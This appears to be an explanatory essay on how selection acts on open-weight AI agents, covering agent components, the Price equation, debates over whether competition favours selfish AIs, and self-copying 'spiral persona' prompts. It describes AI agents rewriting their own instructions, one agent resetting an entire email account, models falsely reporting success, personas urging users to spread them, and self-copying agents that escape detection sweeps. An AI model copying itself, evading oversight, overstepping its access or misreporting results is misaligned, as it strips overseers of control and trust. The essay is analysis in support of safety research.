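# Units and agents of selection in open-weight AI ecosystems

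## How open-weight agents are built, copied and changed

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are public. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through a service. People who download an open-weight model retrain it, add instructions, build software around it and publish the results. Other people copy some of these variants and ignore the rest, so after many rounds a few variants are common and others have disappeared.

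Biologists' terms for populations that change in this way also apply to AI agents if two questions are kept separate. The first is who or what determines which variants are copied. This selector may be a person choosing among the available models or an agent that sets up copies of itself. The second is what a copy inherits, which may be the weights, the instructions, the surrounding software or the whole arrangement. The heritable unit is whatever passes from parent to offspring and makes them alike. Safety depends on both answers, since a tendency to refuse harmful requests spreads only to copies that inherit whatever carries it.

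### The parts of one agent

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and had twenty researchers probe and attack them for two weeks. One agent, Ash, for example, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that links a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files and a scheduler.

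The weights are by far the largest part of an open-weight agent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to its listing on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a successor from mid-2026, gives 2.8 trillion, and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the K3 files at roughly 1.4 terabytes. Mid-sized models are much smaller. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 51.8 gibibytes, or 28.8 in a compressed 8-bit version. Copying any of these models takes only bandwidth and disk space, though running K3 takes a server with several specialised processors.

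There are few legal obstacles to copying or changing open-weight models. Moonshot AI's K3 licence, for example, lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and sell the weights free of charge. Its conditions apply to large businesses. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, and the most widely used or highest-earning products must display the model's name. Anyone with enough computing power can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. Fine-tuning need not change the model's size. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and it scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters.

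Ash could not do any of this. Its virtual machine had a 20-gigabyte disk, and OpenClaw reached the model through an API, a remote connection to a server that holds the weights. An agent set up this way could copy its entire disk without copying its weights.

A system prompt is standing text that the model receives before each task and frames how it behaves. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on Mac computers, reproduces a shortened version of the system prompt that OpenClaw assembles. The full prompt has more than 33,000 characters and 675 lines. About 414 of those lines come from seven files in the agent's workspace, which OpenClaw generates from templates on a fresh installation. Several of them are identity files, small text files that hold an agent's persona, aims and working rules. AGENTS.md contains the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and behavioural boundaries,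 and IDENTITY.md the agent's name and self-description. At one byte per character, the full prompt is about 33 kilobytes, or about a forty-millionth of the size of K3.

Anyone who can read these files can copy and paste them. Both the owner and the agent can rewrite them. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash and the other agents could modify every file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) notes that although the model can write the files' contents, the host or developer controls which files enter the prompt and how much of each. By default, OpenClaw cuts a file off at 20,000 characters.

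OpenClaw is Ash's scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action. Many engineers call it a harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven such programs and found the same seven subsystems in all of them, if sometimes only as a deliberate absence:

- a loop that alternates between calling the model and carrying out actions
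- the connection to the model
- tools
- memory
- safety and permissions
- coordination of sub-agents
- ways for users to add capabilities

The smallest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, does all this in about 100 lines of code. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines, and OpenClaw has on the order of half a million. Anyone can copy and rewrite an open-source scaffold. Ash may have come close to being able to do this too, because the researchers gave their agents unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights.

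The meaning of "scaffold" varies. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) count the system prompt as part of the scaffold because both are fixed while the model runs. For questions of inheritance, the word is better kept for the program alone, since a person can carry a prompt from one program to another. Their experiment shows how far the weights and everything else can vary separately. The test was to choose the correct criminal charge from 191 in Chinese law. They first kept the weights of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, fixed and had a second AI revise the scaffold, which raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. When they then trained the weights too, accuracy reached 70.1%.

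The last component is the operator's configuration. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, and the configuration is the full set of the operator's choices: model, prompt, scaffold, tools, permissions and budget. The configuration file is small, but in practice the configuration also includes things that can't be downloaded, such as Ash's Discord and email accounts, and a good deal of labour. Shapira and colleagues describe the setup as messy and failure-prone. They installed missing software by hand and sometimes used other AI agents to finish the job. Someone else could therefore copy Ash's model, scaffold and text within hours but still not have its mailbox. The operator controls most changes to the configuration, but not all. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, one of OpenClaw's tools lets the model change which model the current session uses.

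### Where a safety disposition can sit

A safety disposition is a stable tendency to refuse harmful requests, stay within authorised limits and accept correction. An agent's conduct has several sources, though people speak of its safety disposition as a property of the model. Shapira and colleagues divide responsibility for these sources between the company that supplies the model, which shapes behaviour through training and system-level constraints, and the owner, who shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. It helps to distinguish four locations of these influences when tracing what a copy inherits.

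| Location | Example | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model declines a harmful request even with no rules in its prompt | Anyone who retrains the downloaded weights |
| Text | Safety boundaries written in SOUL.md | The owner, and any agent that can edit its own files |
| Scaffold code | A check that stops a command until a person approves it | Anyone who edits or replaces the program |
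| Permissions | Read-only access to the owner's calendar | The operator, who controls the account |

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, treats the identity files and the system prompt together as the agent's behavioural policy. This text affects the agent's behaviour only if the model follows it. OpenClaw's TOOLS.md, for example, contains notes about tools but does not affect which tools the agent can use.

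Code and permissions constrain an agent whatever its model outputs. They are strictly restraints rather than dispositions, but they are worth including because an outside observer can't easily separate the two. An agent that will not delete files looks the same whether it was trained not to or its account lacks permission, and the difference shows only when someone moves one part of the agent without the others.

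Scaffolds differ greatly in how much restraint they supply. For mini-SWE-agent, Barbaste and colleagues list limits on cost and number of steps, and a sandbox that uses Docker or similar software to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. Codex has its own sandbox for three operating systems, along with written rules and a second model that reviews requests for approval. OpenClaw had no sandbox in the version they examined. Shapira and colleagues therefore gave each agent an isolated virtual machine. Ash's isolation was thus part of the operator's configuration, and a person who copied only OpenClaw would not have received it. Barbaste and colleagues also observed that, between April and July 2026, developers moved rules of behaviour from prompt text into configuration.

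The source of a refusal can sometimes be identified. Shapira and colleagues placed no restrictions on tool use, yet in one of their trials an agent refused to help with email spoofing (sending mail under a false sender's name). The refusal therefore probably came from the weights or the text, not from permissions. Other episodes are harder to trace to one source. A researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The email program had no command for deleting a single message, so Ash offered several alternatives and, with the researcher's agreement, reset the whole account. A better-trained model might have stopped, a rule in AGENTS.md might have made Ash consult its owner first, and a delete command would have made the reset unnecessary.

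### Variation, heredity and fitness

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population vary in form and behaviour; variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to later generations are correlated. The population evolves while all three conditions hold. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea and proposes two new formulations, but Lewontin's version is adequate here.

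Lewontin's account is useful because it is general. It requires no genes and no particular mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parents and offspring can arise from culture or from copying a file. It also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, one person's download of a model takes nothing from anyone else, but a model that people copy faster still gains share.

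Fitness here means the expected number of copies a variant leaves in the next round, and implies no merit. It depends on the environment as well as the variant, which Lewontin illustrates with experiments on self-copying RNA molecules in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical present, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. Similarly, a model that readily refuses requests could be fitter than other variants among hospitals but less fit among spammers.

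Heredity is the condition that needs the most care with AI agents, because it is often unclear who an agent's parent is. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group that ran several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, reports that one of them, Flux, started through a conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of being set up by a human. Flux used the same model and scaffold as Ash but had its own character. The two have identical weights, as does every other agent on Kimi K2.5, but judged by their identity files they may be only distantly related.

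### What is copied and what meets the environment

The biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull introduced terms for this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), Dawkins used "replicator" for anything that is copied and "vehicle" for the larger entity that houses replicators and helps to propagate them. A deer, for example, is a vehicle for its genes, which are replicators. Hull narrowed "replicator" to "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication" and replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in such a way that some replicators leave more copies than others.

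The running agent is an interactor. It answers mail, completes or botches jobs, and pleases or annoys its owner. The weights file, the prompt and the scaffold's source code are candidate replicators. When someone admires an agent's work and sets up another like it, they are judging the interactor but copying whichever files they happen to take.

Two of Dawkins's finer distinctions also apply to open-weight agents. He distinguished germ-line replicators, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, which can have an indefinitely long line of descendants, from dead-end replicators, such as the DNA in its wing. A checkpoint published on Hugging Face is a germ-line replicator, while the same weights in the memory of a server about to shut down are a dead-end one. He also distinguished active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, which have no outward effect.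 Any text in an identity file beyond OpenClaw's limit of 20,000 characters is passive, because it is copied with the file but never reaches the model, so a safety rule at the end of an overlong file would be copied intact but have no effect.

Replicators that are usually inherited together, such as strongly linked genes, do not behave as separate units, and some have argued on this ground for treating the entire genome as the unit. OpenClaw's templates and code are linked in much the same way, because every new installation creates both, but the link lasts only until an owner or an agent starts editing. Developmental systems theory drops the distinction between replicator and interactor and treats the whole developing system as the thing that evolves. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be the operator's entire configuration.

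Selection can also act in opposite directions at different levels. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* crowds out the normal particle inside the cell, but a mould with only the mutant particle dies. Similarly, a passage of prompt text could spread well from agent to agent while making each agent that has it less useful to its owner.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us when a population will evolve but not by how much. For that there is an equation due to George Price, which splits the change in any average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Let z be 1 for an agent that has a safety disposition and 0 for one that lacks it, so that the average of z, written Z, is the share of safe agents. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves, and W the average of w. Let z′ be the average trait value among an agent's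 own copies. Then the change in the safe share over one round is

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E[w × (z′ − z)] / W

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. E is the average over the present population. The first term, the selection term, is negative when safe agents leave fewer copies than the others. The second, the transmission term, is negative when copies tend to lack a trait their parents had, and it gives more weight to parents with more copies. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives the same equation as a step toward a model of AI systems that design their own successors, and calls the second term the mutation term.

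Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 agents are safe and leave 1.0 copies each on average, while the other 40 are unsafe and leave 1.2. One in ten copies of safe agents loses the trait (a transmission loss of 10%), and no copy of an unsafe agent gains it. The safe agents leave 60 copies, of which 54 are still safe, and the unsafe agents leave 48. The next round therefore has 54 safe agents out of 108, and the safe share has dropped from 0.60 to 0.50.

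Average fitness W is 1.08, and the two terms come out as follows:

- Selection: (0.60 × 1.0 − 1.08 × 0.60) / 1.08 = −0.048 / 1.08, or about −0.044
- Transmission: 0.60 × 1.0 × (−0.10) / 1.08 = −0.060 / 1.08, or about −0.056

More than half of the decline thus comes from imperfect copying, not from anybody preferring unsafe agents. If both kinds left 1.2 copies each, the safe share would still fall to 0.54. If copying were perfect and only the difference in fitness remained, it would fall to about 0.56. To hold the share at 0.60 despite a 10% loss, safe agents would have to leave 1.6 copies each, a third more than the others' 1.2.

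The 10% covers everything that can go wrong between parent and copy, and the actual figure depends on where the trait is stored and which parts of the agent people copy. If an agent's caution comes entirely from a few lines in SOUL.md, somebody who copies only the weights loses all of it, unless the new installation's template happens to contain similar lines. If the caution comes from the weights and somebody pastes the identity files into an agent with a different model, the new agent is as cautious as that model's training made it. The transmission term can also be positive, for example where operators routinely add safety rules to agents whose predecessors had none.

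## Who does the selecting: human adopters or the agents themselves

The worked example of the Price equation gave unsafe agents 1.2 copies each and safe agents 1.0, but did not explain the difference. Customers may prefer agents that refuse less, or agents may copy themselves, with the less restrained ones doing so faster. These two possibilities call for different remedies. Customers respond to prices, laws and bad experiences, and may come to want more cautious agents. A program that copies itself keeps spreading regardless of what people want, until somebody manages to stop it.

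### Making, copying and keeping

The roles of maker, copier and selector are easy to confuse. A maker produces a new variant, for instance by retraining weights or editing a prompt. A copier duplicates a variant by downloading it or starting a new installation. A selector determines which variants persist and are copied further. One hobbyist might fill all three roles by adjusting a model, installing it on ten machines and deleting the versions they dislike, but more often several parties share the roles.

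A party is a selector if, with the same variants available, different ones would have become common had that party wanted something else. A population can have many selectors at once. It can also have none, in which case selection is blind and variants simply differ in how well they copy themselves.

The roles affect different terms of the Price equation. Makers and copiers affect z′, the trait value among an agent's copies, because a maker can alter the trait and a copier can omit the file that carries it. The selector affects w, the number of copies each variant leaves. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich similarly separate the direction of variation from the guidance of selection, and consider the guidance of selection more consequential. A breeder can start from random mutations and still get the desired animal.

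Selection can depend on tests that humans choose or on competition among the programs themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a language model rewrites a coding agent to produce a new version. The new version then takes two sets of programming tests, and its score largely determines whether further versions will be built from it. Although an AI makes the new versions, the researchers chose the tests, and different tests would have favoured different agents. Tierra, a program that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, had no tests. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours,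 and the neighbours then evolved resistance.

| Process | Maker | Copier | What determines which copies persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing of retrained open-weight models | People who fine-tune them | People who download them | Adopters' choices |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | The researchers' software | Tests that the researchers chose |
| Tierra | Random changes | The programs | Competition for memory and processor time |
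| An agent that installs copies of itself on its owner's server | The agent, if it alters the copies | The agent | The owner, if the owner reviews the copies |

An agent that copies itself is therefore not necessarily the selector. AI systems that design their own successors, as in Harris's model, are makers, and they are also selectors only if they decide which designs to keep. Even then, selection need not be blind. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI with foresight could plan its descendants much as a breeder does. People could lose control of AI reproduction without blind selection taking over.

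### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Much of the dispute goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents differ from one another, because many groups will adapt them to their own purposes.
2. New agents resemble earlier ones. Developers copy old agents, modify them or imitate what they do, and any of these is enough.
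3. Some agents spread more than others.
4. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and to drop human checks that slow them down.
5. The most effective agents tend to be selfish.
6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" is used here in a technical sense, for any behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Lions that kill a rival's cubs are selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job often is too. Calling an AI selfish in this sense is a much weaker claim than saying it deceives people or seeks power, the traits that worry Hendrycks, so evidence of such selfishness doesn't establish those traits.

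Premises 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions, and open-weight models meet them. The dispute is over premises 4 and 5. Hendrycks supports premise 4 with a story of gradual delegation. Supervisors at first check an AI's output carefully, but after months without a correction, the company removes the check to save time. After the AI has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions, the company just asks it for a new campaign. Later the company gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In this story, companies that hold back lose business to competitors that delegate more.

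The case for premise 5 rests on side-constraints, the limits an owner places on how an agent may reach its goal. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid detection. The less constrained agent may seldom break the law, but it does better when breaking the law helps it reach its goal.

Almost all the selectors in Hendrycks's argument are people. Companies choose agents, and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. AIs take over the selecting only later, when they run the projects that develop new AIs. Hendrycks also lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread, and this trait helps an agent only if there is a user to deceive. The first stage of the argument is therefore about what human adopters reward.

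Premise 5 needs more support here than it gets. An owner who answers for an agent's offences gains from them only if the profit exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If an offence earns $10,000 and carries a fine of $200,000, the owner profits on average only while the chance of detection is below 5%. Whether competition rewards the looser agent therefore depends on enforcement and on who bears the harm. Hendrycks allows for something like this, since one version of the loose constraint is to weigh fines against profits. He also grants that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle altogether.

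### Domestication and degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that those conditions are a minimum, which very different processes can meet. They use the idea of Darwinian spaces, from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which places each evolving population on several scales. These include how faithfully copying preserves traits and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. They also include how smooth the fitness landscape is (roughly, whether small changes have small effects) and how far a population separates reproductive cells from the rest of the body.

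Bacteria and beetles are close to the fully Darwinian end of most of these scales. Empires are marginal cases because some grow more than others but they have no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without varying. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be marginal too, because engineers redesign systems in large leaps and developers borrow freely from one another, especially where a company publishes its work openly. As a result, lines of descent become tangled and, in their view, natural selection weakens.

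The point about borrowing is less convincing than the rest. Bacteria also pass genes sideways between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Borrowing makes it harder to say which agent descends from which, but a piece of code or text that moves between lineages can itself be under strong selection.

Boudry and Friederich's main argument concerns who controls reproduction. Biologists commonly call an animal population domesticated if people decide which animals breed. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The premises are easy to satisfy because they count breeding as natural selection, but the prediction of selfishness holds only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks dismisses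 the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. That may be right for defining evolution, but the distinction is necessary for predicting which traits will evolve.

Boudry and Friederich are clear that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI systems. So the argument replaces a general prediction about selfishness with a question about what the breeders want. They suggest the answer may be reassuring, since airlines and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, for instance, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

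The airline and nuclear cases apply only partly to AI agents. Airline passengers choose an airline knowing that they will be on the plane. Someone who adopts an agent to send spam or run scams bears little of the harm it does, and has no reason to prefer a more scrupulous one. Nuclear regulators also deal with a modest number of large, fixed sites, whereas anybody can make a new variant of an open-weight model at home. Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences, that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its inner workings are opaque. They reply that opacity was normal for most of the history of breeding. But their own example shows that opacity can be dangerous, since breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene they knew nothing about.

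Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", as escaped livestock do, and blind selection might well favour self-preservation and dominance. But Boudry and Friederich deny that a competitive market amounts to this.

### The PNAS exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that distinguishes two scenarios, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The distinction is similar to the one between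 domesticated and feral. The Brighter Side of News reports that the three consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe and acknowledge that current self-improving systems mostly remain in sandboxes. They disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how stable the breeder scenario is.

One argument that AI systems may be harder to control than domesticated plants and animals concerns the traits being selected. Breeders of plants and animals selected for traits that had no bearing on control, such as milk yield in cows. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or evade them.

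The other reason is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to the way antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Suppose 1,000 agents are copying themselves and 10 of them are hard to detect. Each round, a sweep removes 90% of the detectable agents and 20% of the evasive ones, and then every survivor makes one copy of itself.

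| Round | Detectable agents | Evasive agents | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 198 | 16 | 7% |
| 2 | 40 | 26 | 39% |
| 3 | 8 | 41 | 84% |
| 4 | 2 | 66 | 98% |

The total number of agents falls from 1,000 to 49 over three rounds of the sweep, then starts to rise because nearly all the remaining agents are evasive. Müller and colleagues infer that human control over AI reproduction must be central and complete, but the arithmetic supports only the weaker conclusion that control must keep every variant, including those that appear later, below an average of one surviving descendant per agent. If the sweep removed 60% of the evasive agents each round, their share would still rise, but their number would shrink by a fifth each round until none remained. Even this weaker requirement is very demanding, and complete central control cannot be achieved for models that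 anyone can already download.

Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary that condenses the essay on brooms. It answers the point about cognitive ability with the example of chess programs, which have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability alone does not produce a wish to escape, but it shows little about agents with a command line and an email account, because a chess program can only play chess.

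In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that copying and modifying open-weight models takes few resources and that many selectors shape the models' fitness, so the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes led to different breeds. Boudry is right that the selectors are human, by the test of whether changing what a party wants would change what gets selected. But people with different tastes can still share a preference. If spammers, novelists and security testers all dislike refusals, each for their own reasons, their choices will reduce refusals across the whole population of models.

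Müller and colleagues also argue that selection happens in stages. A company may select for docility, but downstream platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry grants this but replies that the resulting harm comes from human aims, not blind evolution. His point about causes is fair, but it doesn't help predict whether a safety disposition will survive the later stages, since criminals can remove it deliberately and blind selection can also eliminate it.

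In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they concede that evolution did not produce this ability. More generally, they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible damage.

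Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, and that the precautionary principle has done harm before, for example by holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. If some escape, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. This precedent is weaker than it looks, since *The Selfish Machine?* itself classes most computer viruses as marginal cases because they don't vary.

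Boudry's account of deception has a similar gap. A deceptive moth has something at stake, because its genes spread if the disguise works. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This may be nearly true of a model that its developer tests closely and then replaces, but it is doubtful for open-weight models, which adopters often choose after a short trial. A model that falsely reports success may be downloaded more often than one that admits failure, even if it has no intention to deceive.

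Boudry leaves unanswered the premise that human selectors want docile agents and can recognise them. The evidence offered for it is that AI companies retrain models that misbehave, and that regulators and consumers prefer obedient ones. But a company can't retrain copies that other people have already downloaded, and its preferences are little evidence of what those people want.

Müller and colleagues do not show how a breeder scenario becomes an ecosystem scenario. Imperfect control selects for escape only if some agents already copy themselves against people's wishes, differ in how well they do it, and pass those differences on to their copies. Self-copying in an experiment meets at most the first of these conditions.

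### Selection without a plan

Both sides draw on Charles Darwin, who used two kinds of human selection to introduce natural selection. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a chosen goal. In unconscious selection, people favour certain plants or animals without intending to change the breed, but it changes anyway.

Most adoption of open-weight models is probably unconscious in this sense. A developer who downloads the model that fixes bugs fastest wants a working program and has no particular view about which models should be common in five years. Developers are still the selectors, because other models would spread if they wanted something else, but nobody chose the overall result. Boudry and Friederich allow that a market can produce outcomes its participants didn't intend, so their position is close to Hendrycks's on this point.

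Unconscious selection can also change traits that nobody looks at. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are cautious, and that adopters care only about speed, making two copies of each fast model and one of each slow model. If 20 of the cautious models are fast, perhaps because checking takes time, adopters make 70 copies of cautious models. If 30 of the other 50 are fast, adopters make 80 copies of those. The cautious share falls from 50% to about 47% in one round, although no adopter objected to caution. If cautious models were fast more often than the others, their share would rise, also without anyone intending it. Darwin noted that people can act only on external and visible characters. A tendency to behave well when no one is watching is not visible in an ordinary trial, so whether it spreads depends largely on which visible traits it happens to accompany.

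House cats raise a different difficulty. Boudry and Friederich call their domestication incomplete at best, because most cats choose their own mates. Although the cats do the copying, people do part of the selecting by feeding some cats and neutering others. "Control of reproduction" does not distinguish between these two roles, so it is unclear how the criterion applies to cats.

Some AI agents may be in the same position. Flux, for example, owed its existence to another agent, Ash. Yet if the researchers decided how long Flux kept running, they were still among its selectors. An operator who loses control of copying can still control how long the copies keep running, provided they are on machines the operator can switch off.

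A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral animals also differ from wild ones. Feral dogs descend from tame ones and keep many of the traits people bred into them. Similarly, an AI lineage that escaped human control would start with whatever dispositions its last human selectors had favoured. How long it kept them would depend on whether they slowed its spread and how faithfully it copied them.

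### Text that asks people to copy it

In 2025 some users of AI chatbots began to post long texts on behalf of what they took to be awakened AI characters. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and named these characters spiral personas after the symbol they favoured. Most began with ChatGPT 4o, a closed model, and their number rose sharply in April 2025. Users and personas together wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's conversations, and "spores", fuller records for restoring a particular persona. Users posted seeds and spores online and moved personas to other companies' models, often at the persona's suggestion. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a similar persona.

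In this case a model and a user make the text, and users copy it. Users are also selectors, since the text spreads only if they repost it, and so are forum moderators, who deleted many of the posts. The case is hard because the text may change what the selector wants. Boudry and Friederich consider it pointless to describe a spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders, because the breeders already liked floppy ears. Lopez, by contrast, reports that the users' earlier interests faded from their accounts, and that most did not seem like people who would otherwise have started such a project. If that is right, people selected the text partly because of preferences it had given them.

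The parasitism explanation may not be right for every user. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users who believe a persona is conscious may be trying to help it, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. On this reading, the users are ordinary breeders with a mistaken belief. Account histories can't settle the matter because they show what people did but not why. They also leave out everyone who read a seed and ignored it, so they can't be used to calculate how well any particular text spreads.

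*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that discusses Lopez's findings, identifies the replicator as the underlying pattern of information and the persona as a symptom. A sincere and friendly persona can therefore belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. The essay predicts that different routes of transmission will favour different traits. A pattern that spreads through a long private relationship needs a user who can still function, whereas one that spreads through future models' training data needs only someone to upload the text, so it can do the user more harm. If so, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, and continued uniformity would count against strong selection.

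Open-weight models remove the developer as a selector. A company can retrain a closed model so that it no longer responds to a seed, and the change reaches every user. The company cannot change copies that people run themselves, and a user attached to a persona has good reason to keep the older version.

### An agent that nobody watches

Suppose someone sets up an agent on a rented server, gives it a task and stops checking on it. That person made the first copy and chose its model, prompt and permissions. Whether they remain a selector depends on what happens next.

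An agent that makes no copies has no lineage, so selection can affect only how long it lasts. Owners who otherwise neglect their agents still notice the ones that run up large bills or provoke complaints, and switch them off, so cheap and inconspicuous agents last longest. People are still doing the selecting, but only on the basis of cost and trouble. Some of the surviving agents will be harmless, and others will be doing harm that their owners never hear about.

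If the agent does set up copies and the owner never looks at them, the owner's wishes no longer affect which copies persist. The owner could shut them all down, but that ability doesn't affect selection unless the owner uses it. The copies that persist are the ones that find computing power and avoid removal. This is a small-scale ecosystem scenario, even though a person started it and no one lost control in any dramatic way.

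Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to Müller and colleagues, offer a way to judge such cases. They find the line between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague to enforce, and propose checking an agent and its surroundings for five properties:

- the ability to copy itself or start new instances
- prompts, memories, tools or other parts that persist and can be inherited
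- some means of variation, such as rewriting its own text or code
- pressures that favour some variants, including rewards, market success and evasion
- access to the outside world through browsers, command lines or cloud services

Ash came close to meeting all the conditions. It could rewrite its own operating instructions, had unrestricted use of the command line, and played some part in starting Flux. But it had no population of rivals, and researchers were watching it closely.

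Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and changes to the weights. Whoever runs an open-weight agent would have to do much of that record-keeping, but an owner who has stopped watching the agent is unlikely to keep records of its copies.

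## What human adopters favour when they choose open models

Most open-weight agents, including those whose owners later stop watching them, run on a model that someone chose from many. That person found it on a leaderboard or a sharing site, tried it, downloaded it, and then built on it or dropped it. Variants disappear at each step. A model that nobody finds leaves no copies, however well it behaves, and one that fails a ten-minute trial leaves only one copy on one disk. Much of the difference in fitness between open models therefore depends on what adopters look for.

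### How unequal adoption is

Nobody can count the working copies of an open model, so researchers use downloads as a rough measure of copying. They use derivatives, which are models made by altering an earlier one, to measure descent, and the amount of text that hosting services process to measure use. All of these measures can mislead. Lambert and Brand explain in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour therefore adds far more downloads than a company that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve thousands of customers.

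Even with better counting, a few models receive a very large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day. Of the 851,000 models in the data, the 2,875 that ever reached a weekly top 200 received 49.6% of all downloads. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, according to the company's own review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026).

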